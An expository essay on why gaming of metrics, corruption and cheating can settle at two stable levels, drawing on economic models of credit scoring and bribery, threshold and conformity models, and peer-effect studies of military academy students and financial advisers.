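Suppose that agents differ in quality, with a variance (the usual measure of spread) of 1. An honest agent's score equals its quality, and gaming adds 2 to the score at a cost of 1.2. The evaluator pays each agent according to its estimated quality, using the straight-line formula that best predicts quality from the score. If gaming is unrelated to quality, it adds 4x(1−x) to the variance of the scores. The best weight on the score is the variance of quality divided by the variance of scores:

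weight = 1 / (1 + 4x(1−x))

A gaming agent's estimated quality is higher than an honest one's by 2 times this weight, so the advantage of gaming is

Δ(x) = 2 / (1 + 4x(1−x)) − 1.2

When nobody games, the evaluator gives the score full weight, and the first gamer gains 0.8. As gaming spreads, a high score could come from a good agent or from a gaming one, so the evaluator gives it less weight. At 21% gaming, the weight is 0.6 and a gamer neither gains nor loses. At 50%, the weight is 0.5 and a gamer loses 0.2.

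If gaming spreads further, the scores become easier to interpret again, because almost all of them are inflated by the same amount. At 79% gaming, the weight is back at 0.6. When everyone games, the evaluator subtracts 2 from every score, and the weight returns to 1. An agent who stopped gaming would then save 1.2 but lose 2, because the evaluator would still subtract 2 from the agent's uninflated score. The stable states are therefore 21% and 100% gaming, with a tipping point at 79%.

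If the evaluator kept the weight at 1, Δ would stay at 0.8 for every x, and full gaming would be the only stable state. Adjusting the weight creates the low state, but only if the cost of gaming is between 1 and 2. Below that range, gaming spreads from any start, and above it, gaming dies out.

The metric works better in the high state, where the evaluator can rank agents as accurately as if nobody gamed. Falling predictive accuracy is therefore an unreliable sign of how widespread gaming is. The agents, however, are worse off in the high state, because each spends 1.2 on gaming, compared with an average of 0.25 in the low state. Their average pay is the same in both states because the evaluator's estimates are right on average.

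Credit scoring offers a more detailed model with the same kind of high state. Gamba and Hennesy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, study a lender who predicts repayment from a figure that borrowers report, such as the ratio of a firm's assets to its debts. Before borrowers had any reason to manipulate the figure, the lender estimated a formula from clean data:

credit score = a + b × true figure

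Borrowers with higher scores pay lower interest. In the main version of the model, each borrower can inflate their score by a fixed amount δ, at a private cost that varies by borrower. A borrower does so if the interest saved is worth more than the cost.

If the true figure helps to predict repayment at all, the original formula does not survive its own use. A lender who applies it and then re-estimates it on the manipulated data finds a lower intercept a, a lower slope b, or both. Gamba and Hennesy then look for formulas that remain correct for the borrowers who respond to them. In one such equilibrium, all borrowers manipulate, the slope stays at b, and the intercept falls to a − bδ. The lower intercept exactly cancels the inflation, since

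(a − bδ) + b × (true figure + δ) = a + b × true figure

In this equilibrium, the lender predicts as well as if manipulation were impossible. It exists when even the borrower with the best true figure, who has the least to gain from manipulation, would save enough interest to cover its highest possible cost. Gamba and Hennessy compare it to a 1989 model by Jeremy Stein in which managers secretly borrow, at a cost, to inflate their firms' earnings. Investors expect this, so they still price the shares correctly.

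In their model, unlike in the simple example, the lender's correction for manipulation makes further manipulation more profitable. A better score reduces interest sharply for borrowers who look risky but only slightly for those who already look safe. When the lender lowers the intercept to offset manipulation, every borrower looks riskier, so each saves more by inflating the figure.

Gamba and Hennesy's results allow for a second, low-manipulation equilibrium under the same conditions, but they do not show that one exists. For some ranges of cost, all borrowers manipulate if the lender uses the lower intercept, while some would report honestly if the lender kept the original one. To establish two stable states, one would have to find another formula that remains correct when only some borrowers manipulate, and show that lenders and borrowers return to it after a small disturbance.

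Their calculations do support the idea that uneven gaming harms prediction more than widespread gaming does. As they increased the slope, prediction errors grew and then, over part of the range, shrank because borrowers behaved more alike. They also consider a lender who can commit to a formula in advance, knowing how borrowers will react. If the true figure is only weakly related to repayment, this lender chooses a lower slope to discourage manipulation. If the relation is strong, the lender may choose a higher slope than the clean data justify, so that everyone manipulates and a lower intercept can correct for it.

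Accuracy recovers fully only if everyone inflates by the same amount. In a second version of the model, borrowers choose how much to inflate, and the cost rises with the square of the amount. Borrowers with worse true figures then inflate more, so subtracting one fixed amount can't correct the scores. As the slope rises, manipulation increases and predictions get steadily worse relative to those from clean data.

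### The classic model of two corruption levels

The classic model with two stable levels of misconduct concerns bribery, which differs from metric-gaming in that an official needs a client who is willing to pay. It comes from Andvig and Moene (1990), in *How corruption may corrupt*. Sciensity's *IV. Factors Behind Differential* (2013), a blog post, summarises its assumptions:

- The expected punishment for an official whose corruption comes to light falls as more officials become corrupt, because discovery by a corrupt superior is cheaper than discovery by an honest one.
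- Officials differ in how much it costs them to provide corrupt services. These costs follow a bell-shaped distribution, with most officials near the middle.
- Clients demand fewer corrupt services when bribes are larger. They also demand fewer when corrupt officials are rarer, because it takes longer to find one.

The model has two stable Nash equilibria, states in which no one can gain by changing only their own behaviour. It therefore describes officials who weigh their own gains and costs rather than copy successful colleagues, but it also depends on gaming becoming more advantageous as more of them do it.

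Corrupt superiors produce that rise by taking bribes smaller than the penalty an honest superior would impose. For example, say an official gains 1 from taking bribes and has a 50% chance of being caught. An official who is caught pays a penalty of 4 if the superior is honest, or a bribe of 0.4 if the superior is corrupt. If the share of corrupt officials is x, both among superiors and among the rest, the expected cost of being caught is 0.5 × [4(1−x) + 0.4x], or 2 − 1.8x. Subtracting this from the gain of 1 leaves a net advantage of 1.8x − 1, which is negative when x is below about 0.56 and positive above it.

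The chance of discovery stays at 50% in this example, so even random audits can have a tipping point if the auditors belong to the population they audit and misbehave at the same rate. This applies to Stewart and Plotkin's laboratories, because careless laboratories carry out some of the replications.

Because personal costs follow a bell curve, neither stable state has to be an extreme. Suppose the benefit of corruption, before personal costs such as guilt, equals the share of officials who are corrupt, and personal costs are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Officials take bribes if the benefit exceeds their own cost. When 30% are corrupt, only 25% would choose corruption, so the share falls. When 70% are corrupt, 75% would choose it, so the share rises. The stable states are 8% and 92%, with a tipping point at 50%. If officials differ more, with a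 standard deviation of 0.5, the population settles at 50% from any starting point. Two stable states therefore require feedback strong enough to outweigh the differences between people.

Andvig also drew the argument as a diagram, which the research review *Corruption* applies to tax collectors. One line shows an honest collector's payoff, which falls as corruption spreads. Another shows a corrupt collector's payoff, which starts lower, rises and crosses the honest line at the tipping point. The review gives three reasons for the rise: when many others are corrupt, corrupt collectors feel less guilt, lose less reputation if exposed, and run less risk because investigators are overstretched.

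Once corruption is common, the corrupt payoff falls again, because taxpayers who can choose among many corrupt collectors offer smaller bribes. In the diagram, the corrupt payoff stays above the honest one, so full corruption is stable. If competition for bribes pushed it below the honest payoff, the high-corruption state would be a mix of corrupt and honest collectors, just as gamers and non-gamers coexist when gamers compete for too few prizes.

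The review uses the diagram to address why tax offices with similar pay and monitoring can have very different levels of corruption, and why many officials are honest even where the risk of punishment is tiny. Both observations fit a model with two stable states, but the review concedes that the model is hard to test.

### Would a lone cheat lose?

Much of the disagreement about such models concerns what happens when nearly everyone is honest. Several scholars have compared corruption to the stag hunt, an assurance game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best to hunt whatever the other hunts. On this view, people take bribes because they expect others to, and would stop if they could be sure that everyone else would.

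Global Anticorruption Blog's *Corruption Is Not Mainly an Assurance Problem* (2019) accepts that corruption becomes more attractive as it spreads but doubts that honesty would sustain itself. Its example is 100 companies that all pay bribes to win public contracts. Their managers meet, realise that the bribes cancel out, and agree to stop. But a company that secretly kept bribing while the rest stayed honest could make enormous profits. Some managers would see this and cheat, and others would notice and start bribing again. Their situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by cheating whatever the others do.

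In the notation used here, the objection is that Δ(0) is positive, and the calculation for rank prizes shows when this is true. If ten of the 100 companies win a contract and a bribe guarantees success, a lone briber raises its chance from 10% to 100%. Honesty is then stable only if bribery costs more than 90% of the contract's value, including the expected penalty. If 80 companies win one, a cost above 20% is enough. The objection is therefore strong when few competitors can win and much weaker when most would succeed honestly.

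A pure assurance game needs no punishment to keep people honest. The objection that penalties also matter is therefore convincing against the claim that reassurance alone would end corruption. It is less damaging to the overstretched-enforcement model, which requires only that the authorities can reliably punish cheats when there are few enough for investigators to deal with.

The same blog post also questions using what people say about their motives as evidence. Anna Persson, Bo Rothstein and Jan Teorell concluded from interviews in Kenya and Uganda that corruption there resembled an assurance game. But people in a prisoner's dilemma could also truthfully say that everyone else cheats and that honesty would leave them worse off. Such statements are evidence about Δ(x) when x is high, but not when x is near zero. People may also exaggerate the influence of others to excuse their own conduct.

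In some markets, the advantage of corruption may even shrink as it spreads. A reader's comment below the post gives the example of bribes that lower a company's production costs. These bribes are most valuable when no competitor pays them, because the company loses its edge if others pay too. Stephenson (2020), in *Corruption as a Self-Reinforcing Trap*, describes the belief that corruption feeds on itself as widespread, and an earlier working paper of the same title notes that corruption may limit itself in some cases. Within one organisation, gaming can become safer as it spreads because investigators are overstretched, but also less rewarding because agents compete for bonuses. The sign of Δ(x) depends on the sum of these two effects.

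Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2015) raise a different objection in *A Formal Model of Corruption, Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*. They argue that the mechanism behind multiple levels of corruption "remains unclear and has so far been empirically unfounded". They describe Andvig and Moene's assumption as a lower chance of detection when corruption is common, which differs slightly from Sciensity's description. On either description, the expected penalty falls as corruption spreads.

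Their own model can produce several equilibria through recruitment. People differ in how willing they are to act dishonestly, and this willingness doesn't change. Taxpayers offer bribes only if they think enough tax collectors will accept them, and dishonest people are more attracted to tax collecting if they expect many bribes. Having many dishonest collectors therefore leads to more bribes, which attract more dishonest applicants, while having few gives dishonest people little reason to apply. The model always has at least one equilibrium and can have three, including one with few bribes and one with many.

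Barfort and colleagues built the model to explain studies in which dishonest people were more likely to want public-sector jobs in high-corruption countries and less likely to want them in low-corruption ones. The model fits that pattern, but it does not show that any country has two stable states under the same rules. It also shows that two stable states could arise without imitation. For example, a sales team could have a stable low level of gaming and a stable high one if honest salespeople left when gaming became common and people willing to game replaced them.

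## What happens when agents copy what is common

A population can have two stable states even if the reward for gaming always exceeds the reward for honest work by the same amount. The tipping point then comes from how agents copy each other. If they adopt a behaviour only after seeing several others do it, almost no one copies the first gamer, who may then give up. For the same reason, no one copies a lone honest agent when nearly everyone games.

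### Two crowds that differ by one person

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. In the first crowd, the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, and the chain continues until all 100 are rioting. The second crowd is the same except that someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1. Now nobody will join a single rioter, so only the person with threshold 0 riots.

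The general rule uses F(r), the share of people whose threshold is r or less. If a share r(t) is rioting in one period, the share in the next is

r(t+1) = F[r(t)]

and the crowd comes to rest where F(r) = r. The first crowd can rest only at 100 rioters. The second can rest at 1 or at 100, because if a second person rioted for any reason, the people with threshold 2 would join and the chain would run to the end. Its quiet state therefore can't withstand even one extra rioter.

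A sturdier example uses a bell curve of thresholds, in which the average employee starts gaming once 25% of colleagues do. If the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, gaming that starts from nothing settles at 4%, but gaming that exceeds about 9% spreads to nearly everyone. If it is 13 points, enough people have low thresholds for gaming to reach nearly everyone from any start. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives Granovetter's critical value for the standard deviation as 12.2 points. Two offices whose staff are equally reluctant on average could therefore end up with 4% and nearly 100% of staff gaming, which is why Granovetter warned against inferring people's dispositions from what a group does.

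Granovetter's own thresholds depend on payoffs, since joining a riot becomes less risky as it grows, much as gaming does when investigators are overstretched. But Macy and Evtushenko point out that the argument also applies to people who respond to social pressure. The equation is the same in both cases. An observer who knew everyone's threshold still wouldn't know whether gaming becomes more profitable as it spreads or only more normal. (They also found that slight randomness in individual behaviour can produce spontaneous instigators, who may set off a group that would otherwise stay quiet.)

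### When one example is not enough

Granovetter's simple version makes no provision for people who drop out. An infection model does, and it can also keep payoffs out of the matter. Suppose that, unlike in the simple infection model, an honest agent converts only if two agents it meets at random are both gaming, which happens with probability x². If β is the rate of conversion after such a double exposure, and gaming agents give up at a rate μ, then

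dx/dt = βx²(1−x) − μx

The population can rest at x = 0 or wherever

x(1−x) = μ/β

The left-hand side is never larger than 1/4, so this second condition has solutions only if β is at least 4μ. When β exceeds 4μ, there are two solutions, one on each side of 0.5. With β = 5 and μ = 1, the solutions are x = 0.28 and x = 0.72. Between these values, gaming agents recruit others faster than they give up gaming, so x rises to 0.72. Below 0.28, x falls to zero. The stable states are therefore 0 and 72% gaming, and the tipping point is 28%.

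The state with no gaming is stable however large β is. At β = 5, when 1% of agents are gaming, each of them recruits at a rate of only 5 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.05, and gives up at a rate of 1, so gaming declines. A larger β lowers the tipping point, to about 1% at β = 100, but never removes it.

The stable share of gamers cannot grow smoothly from zero as β rises, as it can under simple contagion, because no stable level exists between zero and 50%. If β slowly fell from 5 in a population with 72% gaming, the share would still be 61% at β = 4.2, but it would collapse to zero once β fell below 4.

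The equation becomes easier to compare with the replicator equation in this form:

dx/dt = x(1−x)[βx − μ/(1−x)]

The expression in square brackets replaces Δ(x). It is negative at x = 0, rises through zero as a tipping point requires, and falls again near x = 1. The upward crossing occurs even though no payoff has changed.

The result depends on how often a single exposure is enough to convert an honest agent. If single exposures convert honest agents at a rate β₁, the total conversion rate is (β₁x + 5x²)(1−x), with μ still equal to 1. If β₁ is 0.5, the tipping point drops from 28% to 13%. If β₁ is above 1, each early gamer recruits more than one other through single exposures alone, so the honest state is unstable and any outbreak grows to about 80%. A sizeable minority of easily persuaded agents would be enough for this to happen.

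### Copying that depends on both payoffs and numbers

*Social learning with complex contagion* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2024) combines the need for repeated exposure with copying based on payoffs. In its model, each agent in a population of N interacts with n others chosen at random. One agent then decides in two steps whether to change its behaviour.

1. It looks at what share of the agents it met behave differently from itself. It considers switching only if this share reaches a threshold M, which it draws afresh each time from the range 0 to 1, with probability density γM^(γ−1).
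2. If the share is high enough, it switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−sG)), where G is the payoff of the other behaviour minus that of its own. The number s, the strength of selection, sets how much payoffs matter.

The exponent γ determines how an agent responds to how common a behavior is. If a share y of the agents it met behave differently, it considers switching when its threshold is no higher than y, which has probability y^γ. When γ = 1, all thresholds are equally likely and the probability equals the share, as in ordinary imitation. When γ = 2, high thresholds are more likely than low ones. An honest agent that sees 10% gaming then considers switching only 1% of the time, while a gaming agent that sees 90% honesty considers it 81% of the time. The probabilities are the same if an agent meets just two others and considers switching only when both behave differently from itself.

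Under the switching rule in the second step, agents can move to a behaviour with a lower payoff. When s = 0, an agent that reaches this step switches with probability one-half, whatever the payoffs are. A larger s favours the behaviour with the higher payoff but never rules out the other.

For large N and n, and for payoffs that matter only moderately, the model reduces to a generalised replicator equation:

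dx/dt = x(1−x) · [x^(γ−1)(1+αD) − (1−x)^(γ−1)(1−αD)]

Here x is the share of agents with one of the behaviours, D is that behaviour's payoff advantage and α is s/2. The first term in square brackets comes from agents taking up the behaviour, and the second from agents abandoning it. If γ = 1, the bracket equals 2αD, which gives the ordinary replicator equation at a different speed. If α = 0, agents respond only to how common each behaviour is, not to payoffs.

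### A constant advantage with conformity

Let x be the share gaming and let gaming always pay d more than honesty. This matches the donation game that Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin analyse, in which an agent that refuses to help others always saves the cost of helping. With γ = 1, gaming takes over from any start. With γ = 2, the equation simplifies to

dx/dt = x(1−x)(2x − 1 + αd)

The term 2x − 1 pulls the population towards whatever the majority does, and αd pulls it towards gaming. If αd is less than 1, no gaming and full gaming are both stable, and the tipping point between them is a gaming share of (1 − αd)/2. For αd = 0.4, this is 0.3.

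The flows at 20% gaming show how honesty can persist despite its lower payoff. With αd = 0.4, an agent that considers gaming switches to it 70% of the time, and one that considers honesty switches 30% of the time.

- Honest agents make up 80% of the population. They consider gaming with probability 0.2², or 4%, so the flow into gaming is 0.8 × 0.04 × 0.7 = 0.022.
- Gaming agents make up 20%. They consider honesty with probability 0.8², or 64%, so the flow out of gaming is 0.2 × 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.038.

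Gaming therefore shrinks. At 40% gaming, the same calculation gives 0.067 in and 0.043 out, and gaming grows.

The condition αd < 1 comes from the approximation for moderate payoffs. With the exact switching rule and γ = 2, the tipping point is 1/(1 + e^(2αd)). This is 0.31 for αd = 0.4, close to the approximate value, 0.12 for αd = 1, where the approximation gives zero, and about 0.02 for αd = 2. A larger advantage therefore makes the honest state very fragile but never eliminates it.

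A weak preference for the common behaviour has the same effect. The table uses αd = 0.4 and the approximate equation.

| Exponent γ | Tipping point | Stable share gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 84% |
| 1 | none | 100% |
| 1.1 | 0.02% | 0% or 100% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 0% or 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 0% or 100% |
| 3 | 40% | 0% or 100% |

Any γ above 1 produces two stable states in the equation. But at γ = 1.1 the tipping point is one agent in 5,000, and a single gamer in an organisation of 200 people is a far larger share than that. Anyone claiming that conformity protects honest work therefore has to show that γ is well above 1 for the payoffs in question.

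When γ is below 1, agents respond strongly to rare behaviour. At γ = 0.5, an honest agent that sees 10% gaming considers gaming 32% of the time. This lets gaming spread from a very small share of the population, but it also keeps some agents honest when most are gaming, because rare honesty gets disproportionate attention too. For αd = 0.4, the population settles at 84% gaming from any starting mix of honest agents and gamers.

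### What the simulations check

Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin compared their equation with simulations of 2,500 agents, each of which met 500 others per round. They ran each for a million time steps and averaged the shares over the last 100,000. In the donation game αd was 0.3, which puts the tipping point for γ = 2 at 35% gaming. (A caption in the supplement implies 0.6, but the predictions listed with the results match 0.3.)

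The runs began with 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of agents gaming. With γ = 1, all four ended with every agent gaming. With γ = 2, gaming died out when it started at 20% and took over when it started at any of the three higher shares. With γ = 0.5, the share ended between 76% and 78%, and the prediction was 77.5%. The prediction was less accurate in a coordination game with γ = 0.5, where one run settled at 21% instead of the predicted 15%.

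They also simulated a snowdrift game, in which each behaviour has the advantage when it is rare, as with the shared bonus pool. With γ = 1, the populations settled at about 75% whatever their starting level. With γ = 2, the behaviour died out when it started at 20% and took over when it started at 40% or more. Conformity of this strength can therefore produce two stable states even when the advantage of gaming falls as gaming spreads.

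With more than two behaviours, a population can have more than two stable states. In a version of the model with full cooperation, moderate cooperation and defection, each behaviour was stable when γ exceeded 1, and the population settled on those with higher individual payoffs from a wider range of starting points. If there are several ways to game a metric, a group might likewise settle on one that doesn't have the highest payoff.

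The simulations confirm that the equation describes the model well in large populations where any agent can meet any other. They contain no data on how real agents copy.

### How worse-paying behaviour survives

Game theorists call a behaviour strictly dominated if another behaviour gives a higher payoff whatever everyone else does. Honest work is strictly dominated when gaming has a constant advantage. According to standard results, imitation always eliminates such behaviour. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) traces those results to an assumption about whom agents copy.

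They divide copying into the choice of a behaviour to consider and the decision whether to adopt it. The standard models assume that an agent considers each behaviour with a probability exactly equal to its frequency. If common behaviours get more attention than that, a dominated behaviour can survive. Mertikopoulos and Viossat describe two rules that have this effect:

- Following the majority. An agent meets several others and considers whatever most of them do. This favours common behaviour only if the agent sometimes meets at least three others. With two, it breaks ties at random, and the bias disappears.
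- Seeking confirmation. An agent keeps its behaviour if at least one of the agents it meets shares it. Otherwise it considers copying one of them. With two behaviours and m agents met, this is the same as γ = m in Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's model.

When two behaviours differ slightly in payoff, the worse one provably takes over completely if it starts somewhat above half. The proof covers only small differences, but under particular copying rules the worse behaviour can also win when the difference is large. In one such rule, agents meet three others and adopt the majority's behaviour with a probability proportional to its payoff. If honest work pays 80% as much as gaming, gaming takes over only when more than 39% of agents start out gaming. If honest work pays half as much, that tipping point is still 22%.

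Both results require some agents to switch to behaviour with a lower payoff. That is plausible if they judge a colleague's success without comparing it with their own, or if they cannot measure payoffs well. But Mertikopoulos and Viossat note that if there are only two behaviours and agents switch only to the one with the higher payoff, the other dies out however strongly agents favour what is common. Gamers would then never return to honesty, so even a small outbreak of gaming could only grow.

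The growth might be very slow, though. If honest agents need to see two gamers before they switch, and nobody switches back, then

dx/dt = d·x²(1−x)

With d = 1, gaming takes 92 units of time to rise from 1% to 10%, compared with 2.4 under the replicator equation. An auditor who watched for 20 units would see gaming rise from 1% to about 1.3% and could easily mistake this for a stable honest state.

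With more behaviours to choose from, a dominated one can survive even if agents switch only to behaviours with higher payoffs. Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove this with four behaviours whose relative payoffs keep cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors. Agents keep switching to the dominated behaviour from others whose current payoffs are even lower, and they replace the agents who leave it.

They also describe a form of hysteresis. If two behaviours pay the same and almost everyone uses the first, a growing bonus for the second has no effect until it is large enough to overcome conformity. The population then switches, and it stays with the second behaviour after the bonus is gone, even if that behaviour pays slightly less than the first. In the equation for γ = 2, the population leaves honesty when αd rises above 1 and leaves full gaming only when αd falls below −1, so making gaming unprofitable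 would not be enough to end it.

### How strong is conformity?

The main objection to these models is that they assume conformity. The modeller gets two stable states by setting γ to 2, but not by setting it to 1. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin acknowledge that the relative weight of conformity and payoffs in real populations is unresolved, and that settling it will take empirical data.

The model suggests a way to measure γ. For fixed payoffs, honest agents switch to gaming at a rate proportional to x^γ, where x is the share of gamers they see. If doubling that share from 20% to 40% doubles the rate, γ is 1. If it quadruples the rate, γ is 2. With AI agents, an experimenter can directly vary how many examples of cheating each agent sees.

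*Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* considers agents that interact in groups and finds that the effects of payoff and conformity add up when both are weak. In the expression for switching, conformity gives a behaviour a bonus of λ·ln(*a*/*b*), where *a* agents in the group follow that behaviour and *b* follow the alternative. If honest agents outnumber gamers four to one, the payoff from gaming must be about 1.4λ higher to offset its rarity. Thus λ expresses conformity in units of payoff, and an experimenter could look for the payoff at which agents become indifferent.

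Such experiments have to separate conformity from what people infer about payoffs. An employee who sees many colleagues gaming a metric may conclude that it is safe. Gaming then spreads because its expected payoff has risen, even if the employee has no wish to fit in. A preference for common behaviour can also be sensible. Mertikopoulos and Viossat point out that a risk-averse agent has reason to avoid rare behaviour if little is known about its results.

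Group outcomes alone may not show whether agents are conforming or copying based on payoffs. *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* compares the two processes in a model of cooperation under migration. With two behaviours, pure conformity tips at 50%, while payoff-based copying tips at a share that depends on the penalty for defectors. When that share was also 50%, the two processes looked almost the same. Changing the penalty can tell them apart, because it moves the tipping point only if payoffs matter. But a shift doesn't rule out conformity, since agents may respond both to payoffs and to what is common.

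Conformity also depends on what agents can see, and people who game a metric often hide it. Suppose γ = 2 and αd = 0.4, but observers mistake one gamer in five for an honest worker. The tipping point rises from 30% to 49%, and the high state drops from 100% to 96%. If observers mistake half of all gamers for honest workers, gaming dies out whatever its initial level, because half the population appears honest even when everyone games.

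## Evidence from schools, firms and science

People are more likely to cheat in exams, inflate earnings or pass a polluting car at inspection when those around them do. Several studies show this with designs that rule out the most obvious explanations other than social influence. The effects they estimate are too weak to produce two stable states if social influence is equally strong at every level of gaming. But its strength may vary, and the studies that allow a numerical estimate looked at groups in which gaming was fairly rare.

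### Why similar behaviour does not prove copying

The investment firm Stratton Oakmont was notorious for fraud before it was expelled from the industry. Many of its advisers then moved to other firms, and *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) reports that their new colleagues soon began to commit similar frauds.

The newcomers' colleagues may have copied them. But firms willing to hire from Stratton Oakmont may already have employed dishonest people, or supervised everyone badly. Economists call the difficulty of distinguishing such explanations the identification problem. People in a group may behave alike because they copy each other, because they chose to join people like themselves, or because they face the same incentives.

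Even when people copy each other, the strength of the influence is hard to measure, because each member affects the group while the group affects each member. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem. Once a group's behavior has settled, its average member games exactly as much as the group does. A comparison of averages across settled groups will therefore show members matching their group one for one, whether they influence each other strongly or not at all.

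Early research on students had these problems. McCabe and Trevino found in 1993 that the main factor in whether students cheated was their belief that others were cheating. In *Peer Effects in Academic Cheating* (2008), Carrell, Malmstrom and West argue that the statistical methods of such studies cannot separate the group's influence from the choice of friends. For example, a student might join a fraternity because it keeps a large collection of old exams.

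A convincing study needs people who got new colleagues for reasons unrelated to their own honesty. The study is stronger if it measures those colleagues' conduct from before they met, when the people being studied could not have influenced it, and if it compares people who work for the same employer under the same rules.

### The social multiplier and the slope test

Suppose that a share *a* of a group would game the metric even if nobody else did, and that each member becomes more likely to game it as the group's share x rises:

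probability of gaming = *a* + m·x

The number m measures how strongly members respond to the group. The group settles when the probability equals the share already gaming, which gives

x = *a*/(1−m)

If *a* is 4% and *m* is 0.6, the group settles at 10%. Suppose a new bonus raises *a* by 2 percentage points. The bonus itself adds 2 points of gaming, then members' responses to each other add another 1.2, then 0.72, and so on. The total increase is 2/(1−0.6), or 5 points. The factor 1/(1−*m*), here 2.5, is the social multiplier.

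A large multiplier can make a small change in incentives look like an epidemic, but it doesn't create a second stable state. If the group in the example started at 50% gaming, the rate would fall to 34%, then to 24%, and eventually back to 10%. Any straight-line formula with m below 1 has only one stable state.

Two stable states require a curved response to the existing share of gaming. Just above the low state, the response must be smaller than that share, so that small outbreaks shrink, but at higher levels it must exceed the share, so that large outbreaks grow. Somewhere in between, the response must therefore rise by more than one point for each point of gaming, a slope greater than 1.

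The earlier example of officials whose personal costs follow a bell curve passes this test when the standard deviation of the costs is 0.3. The steepest slope is 1.33, and the two stable states are 8% and 92%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the steepest slope is 0.80, and there is only one stable state. Passing the test does not guarantee two stable states. In the office where employees' thresholds average 25% with a standard deviation of 13 points, the steepest slope is about 3, yet gaming spreads to nearly everyone from any starting level.

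An estimate of m below 1 is also weaker evidence against two stable states than it seems, because the slope is below 1 at any stable state. Among the officials, it is 0.50 at both stable states, 8% and 92%. A researcher who studied small disturbances around either one would find a multiplier of 2 and could wrongly conclude that there was only one stable state. Fitting a straight line to the whole range doesn't solve the problem. Shares lie between 0 and 1, so the average slope over the full range can't exceed 1, however steep the middle is. The officials' response rises from 5% when nobody is corrupt to 95% when everybody is, an average slope of 0.9.

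A proper test therefore has to compare groups at many levels of gaming and look for a bend.

### Cheating at three military academies

Carrell and colleagues used 2,060 replies to an anonymous postal survey of graduates from the 1959 to 2002 classes of the US Military, Naval and Air Force academies. About 17% admitted cheating at the academy, and 53% admitted cheating in high school. The survey recorded each graduate's academy and the four-year span in which they graduated, and graduates who shared both counted as peers.

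Students had limited control over who their classmates were. Applicants usually need a nomination from a member of Congress, who has only a few places at each academy, so the academy an applicant enters depends partly on which places are free. Even so, in the earliest classes, students who had cheated at school tended to be grouped with others who had. This pattern was not statistically significant in later classes, or once Carrell and colleagues allowed for separate trends at each academy.

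In their first estimate, a student was 2.0 to 3.4 percentage points more likely to cheat at the academy, depending on the controls, when the share of peers who had cheated in high school was 10 percentage points higher. The abstract gives a larger figure, 0.33 to 0.47 extra college cheaters for each extra high-school cheater, because it also counts that student's own greater tendency to cheat.

The second estimate is of m itself. Carrell and colleagues first predicted each group's cheating at the academy from its members' cheating in high school, and then measured how individual students responded to the predicted level. This avoids the reflection problem, since the high-school cheating happened before the students met. They estimated m at 0.61 with controls for time and 0.75 without, which imply social multipliers of 2.6 and 3.9. They regard these multipliers as an upper bound, because the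 full multiplier assumes that the chain of influence runs to its end. The multiplier also counts the original cheater, so by these figures each cheater leads to 1.6 to 2.9 others.

This method assumes that peers who cheated at school influence others only by cheating at the academy. These peers may also be more tolerant of cheating, which would encourage others to cheat even if the peers themselves behaved honestly. In that case the estimates of m are too high.

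On the slope test, the academies look like a population with one stable state, because m stays below about 0.9 even allowing for the usual margin of error. But the estimates come from a straight-line fit, so they cannot show whether students respond more steeply once cheating is common. Carrell and colleagues looked for another kind of nonlinearity by comparing the influence of frequent and occasional high-school cheaters. Frequent cheaters seemed far more influential at first, but the two groups had the same effect once the analysis included changes over time. Frequent cheaters influenced weaker students more than stronger ones.

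The data could in principle support a better test. The share of peers who had cheated at school ranged from 26% to 73%, which is wide enough for a bend to appear. But with only about 30 groups, the bend would have to be sharp to be detectable.

Cheating was less common at two of the academies than at the third. Students at those two who knew of suspected cheating were less likely to tolerate it and, after controls for time, more likely to report it. Carrell and colleagues take this as a sign that social norms, rather than overstretched enforcement, drive the effect. These explanations are hard to separate here, because students who report cheats also increase the risk of punishment. The three academies have similar honour codes but different levels of cheating. Two stable states would produce this pattern, but any unrecorded difference between the academies could also produce it.

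All of this evidence relies on graduates' own accounts, sometimes given decades later. Two findings offer some support for those accounts. When Malmstrom surveyed the same classes again in 2004, the reported level of cheating had changed significantly in only two of 30 groups. At one academy, admitted cheating also rose and fell with the number of official honour cases, with about one case for every three admitted cheaters.

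### Financial advisers with new colleagues

Company mergers provide a cleaner change of co-workers. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) covers more than 26,000 cases of misconduct by financial advisers in the United States between 1999 and 2011. These include selling clients unsuitable investments, trading without permission and trading excessively to earn commission. Excessive trading is metric-gaming in the sense used here because it raises an adviser's sales without serving the client. A complaint counted if the adviser paid a settlement of at least $10,000 or lost at arbitration (Dimmock and Gerken, 2018, *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*).

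Suppose one firm buys another, and both have branches in Atlanta and Boston. The acquired firm's Atlanta advisers have a history of misconduct, and everyone else has a clean record. After the merger, the buyer's Atlanta advisers work alongside them, while its Boston advisers get honest new colleagues. Both groups have the same employer and went through the same merger, and neither chose its new colleagues. If misconduct among the buyer's advisers then rises more in Atlanta than in Boston, the new colleagues are the most likely reason.

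After a merger, advisers whose new colleagues had a history of misconduct were 37% more likely to commit misconduct than advisers from the same firm who joined branches without such a history. Dimmock and colleagues avoided the reflection problem by measuring the new colleagues' conduct before the merger and the adviser's conduct after it.

The 2015 version, which covers 483 mergers and puts the effect at 38%, reports checks on the remaining explanations:

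- Dimmock and colleagues assigned advisers at random to branches of the merged firm and repeated the analysis 5,000 times. The real effect was more than seven standard deviations above the average of these artificial ones.
- The effect was almost the same after they removed all supervisors from the sample, so dishonest managers don't explain it.
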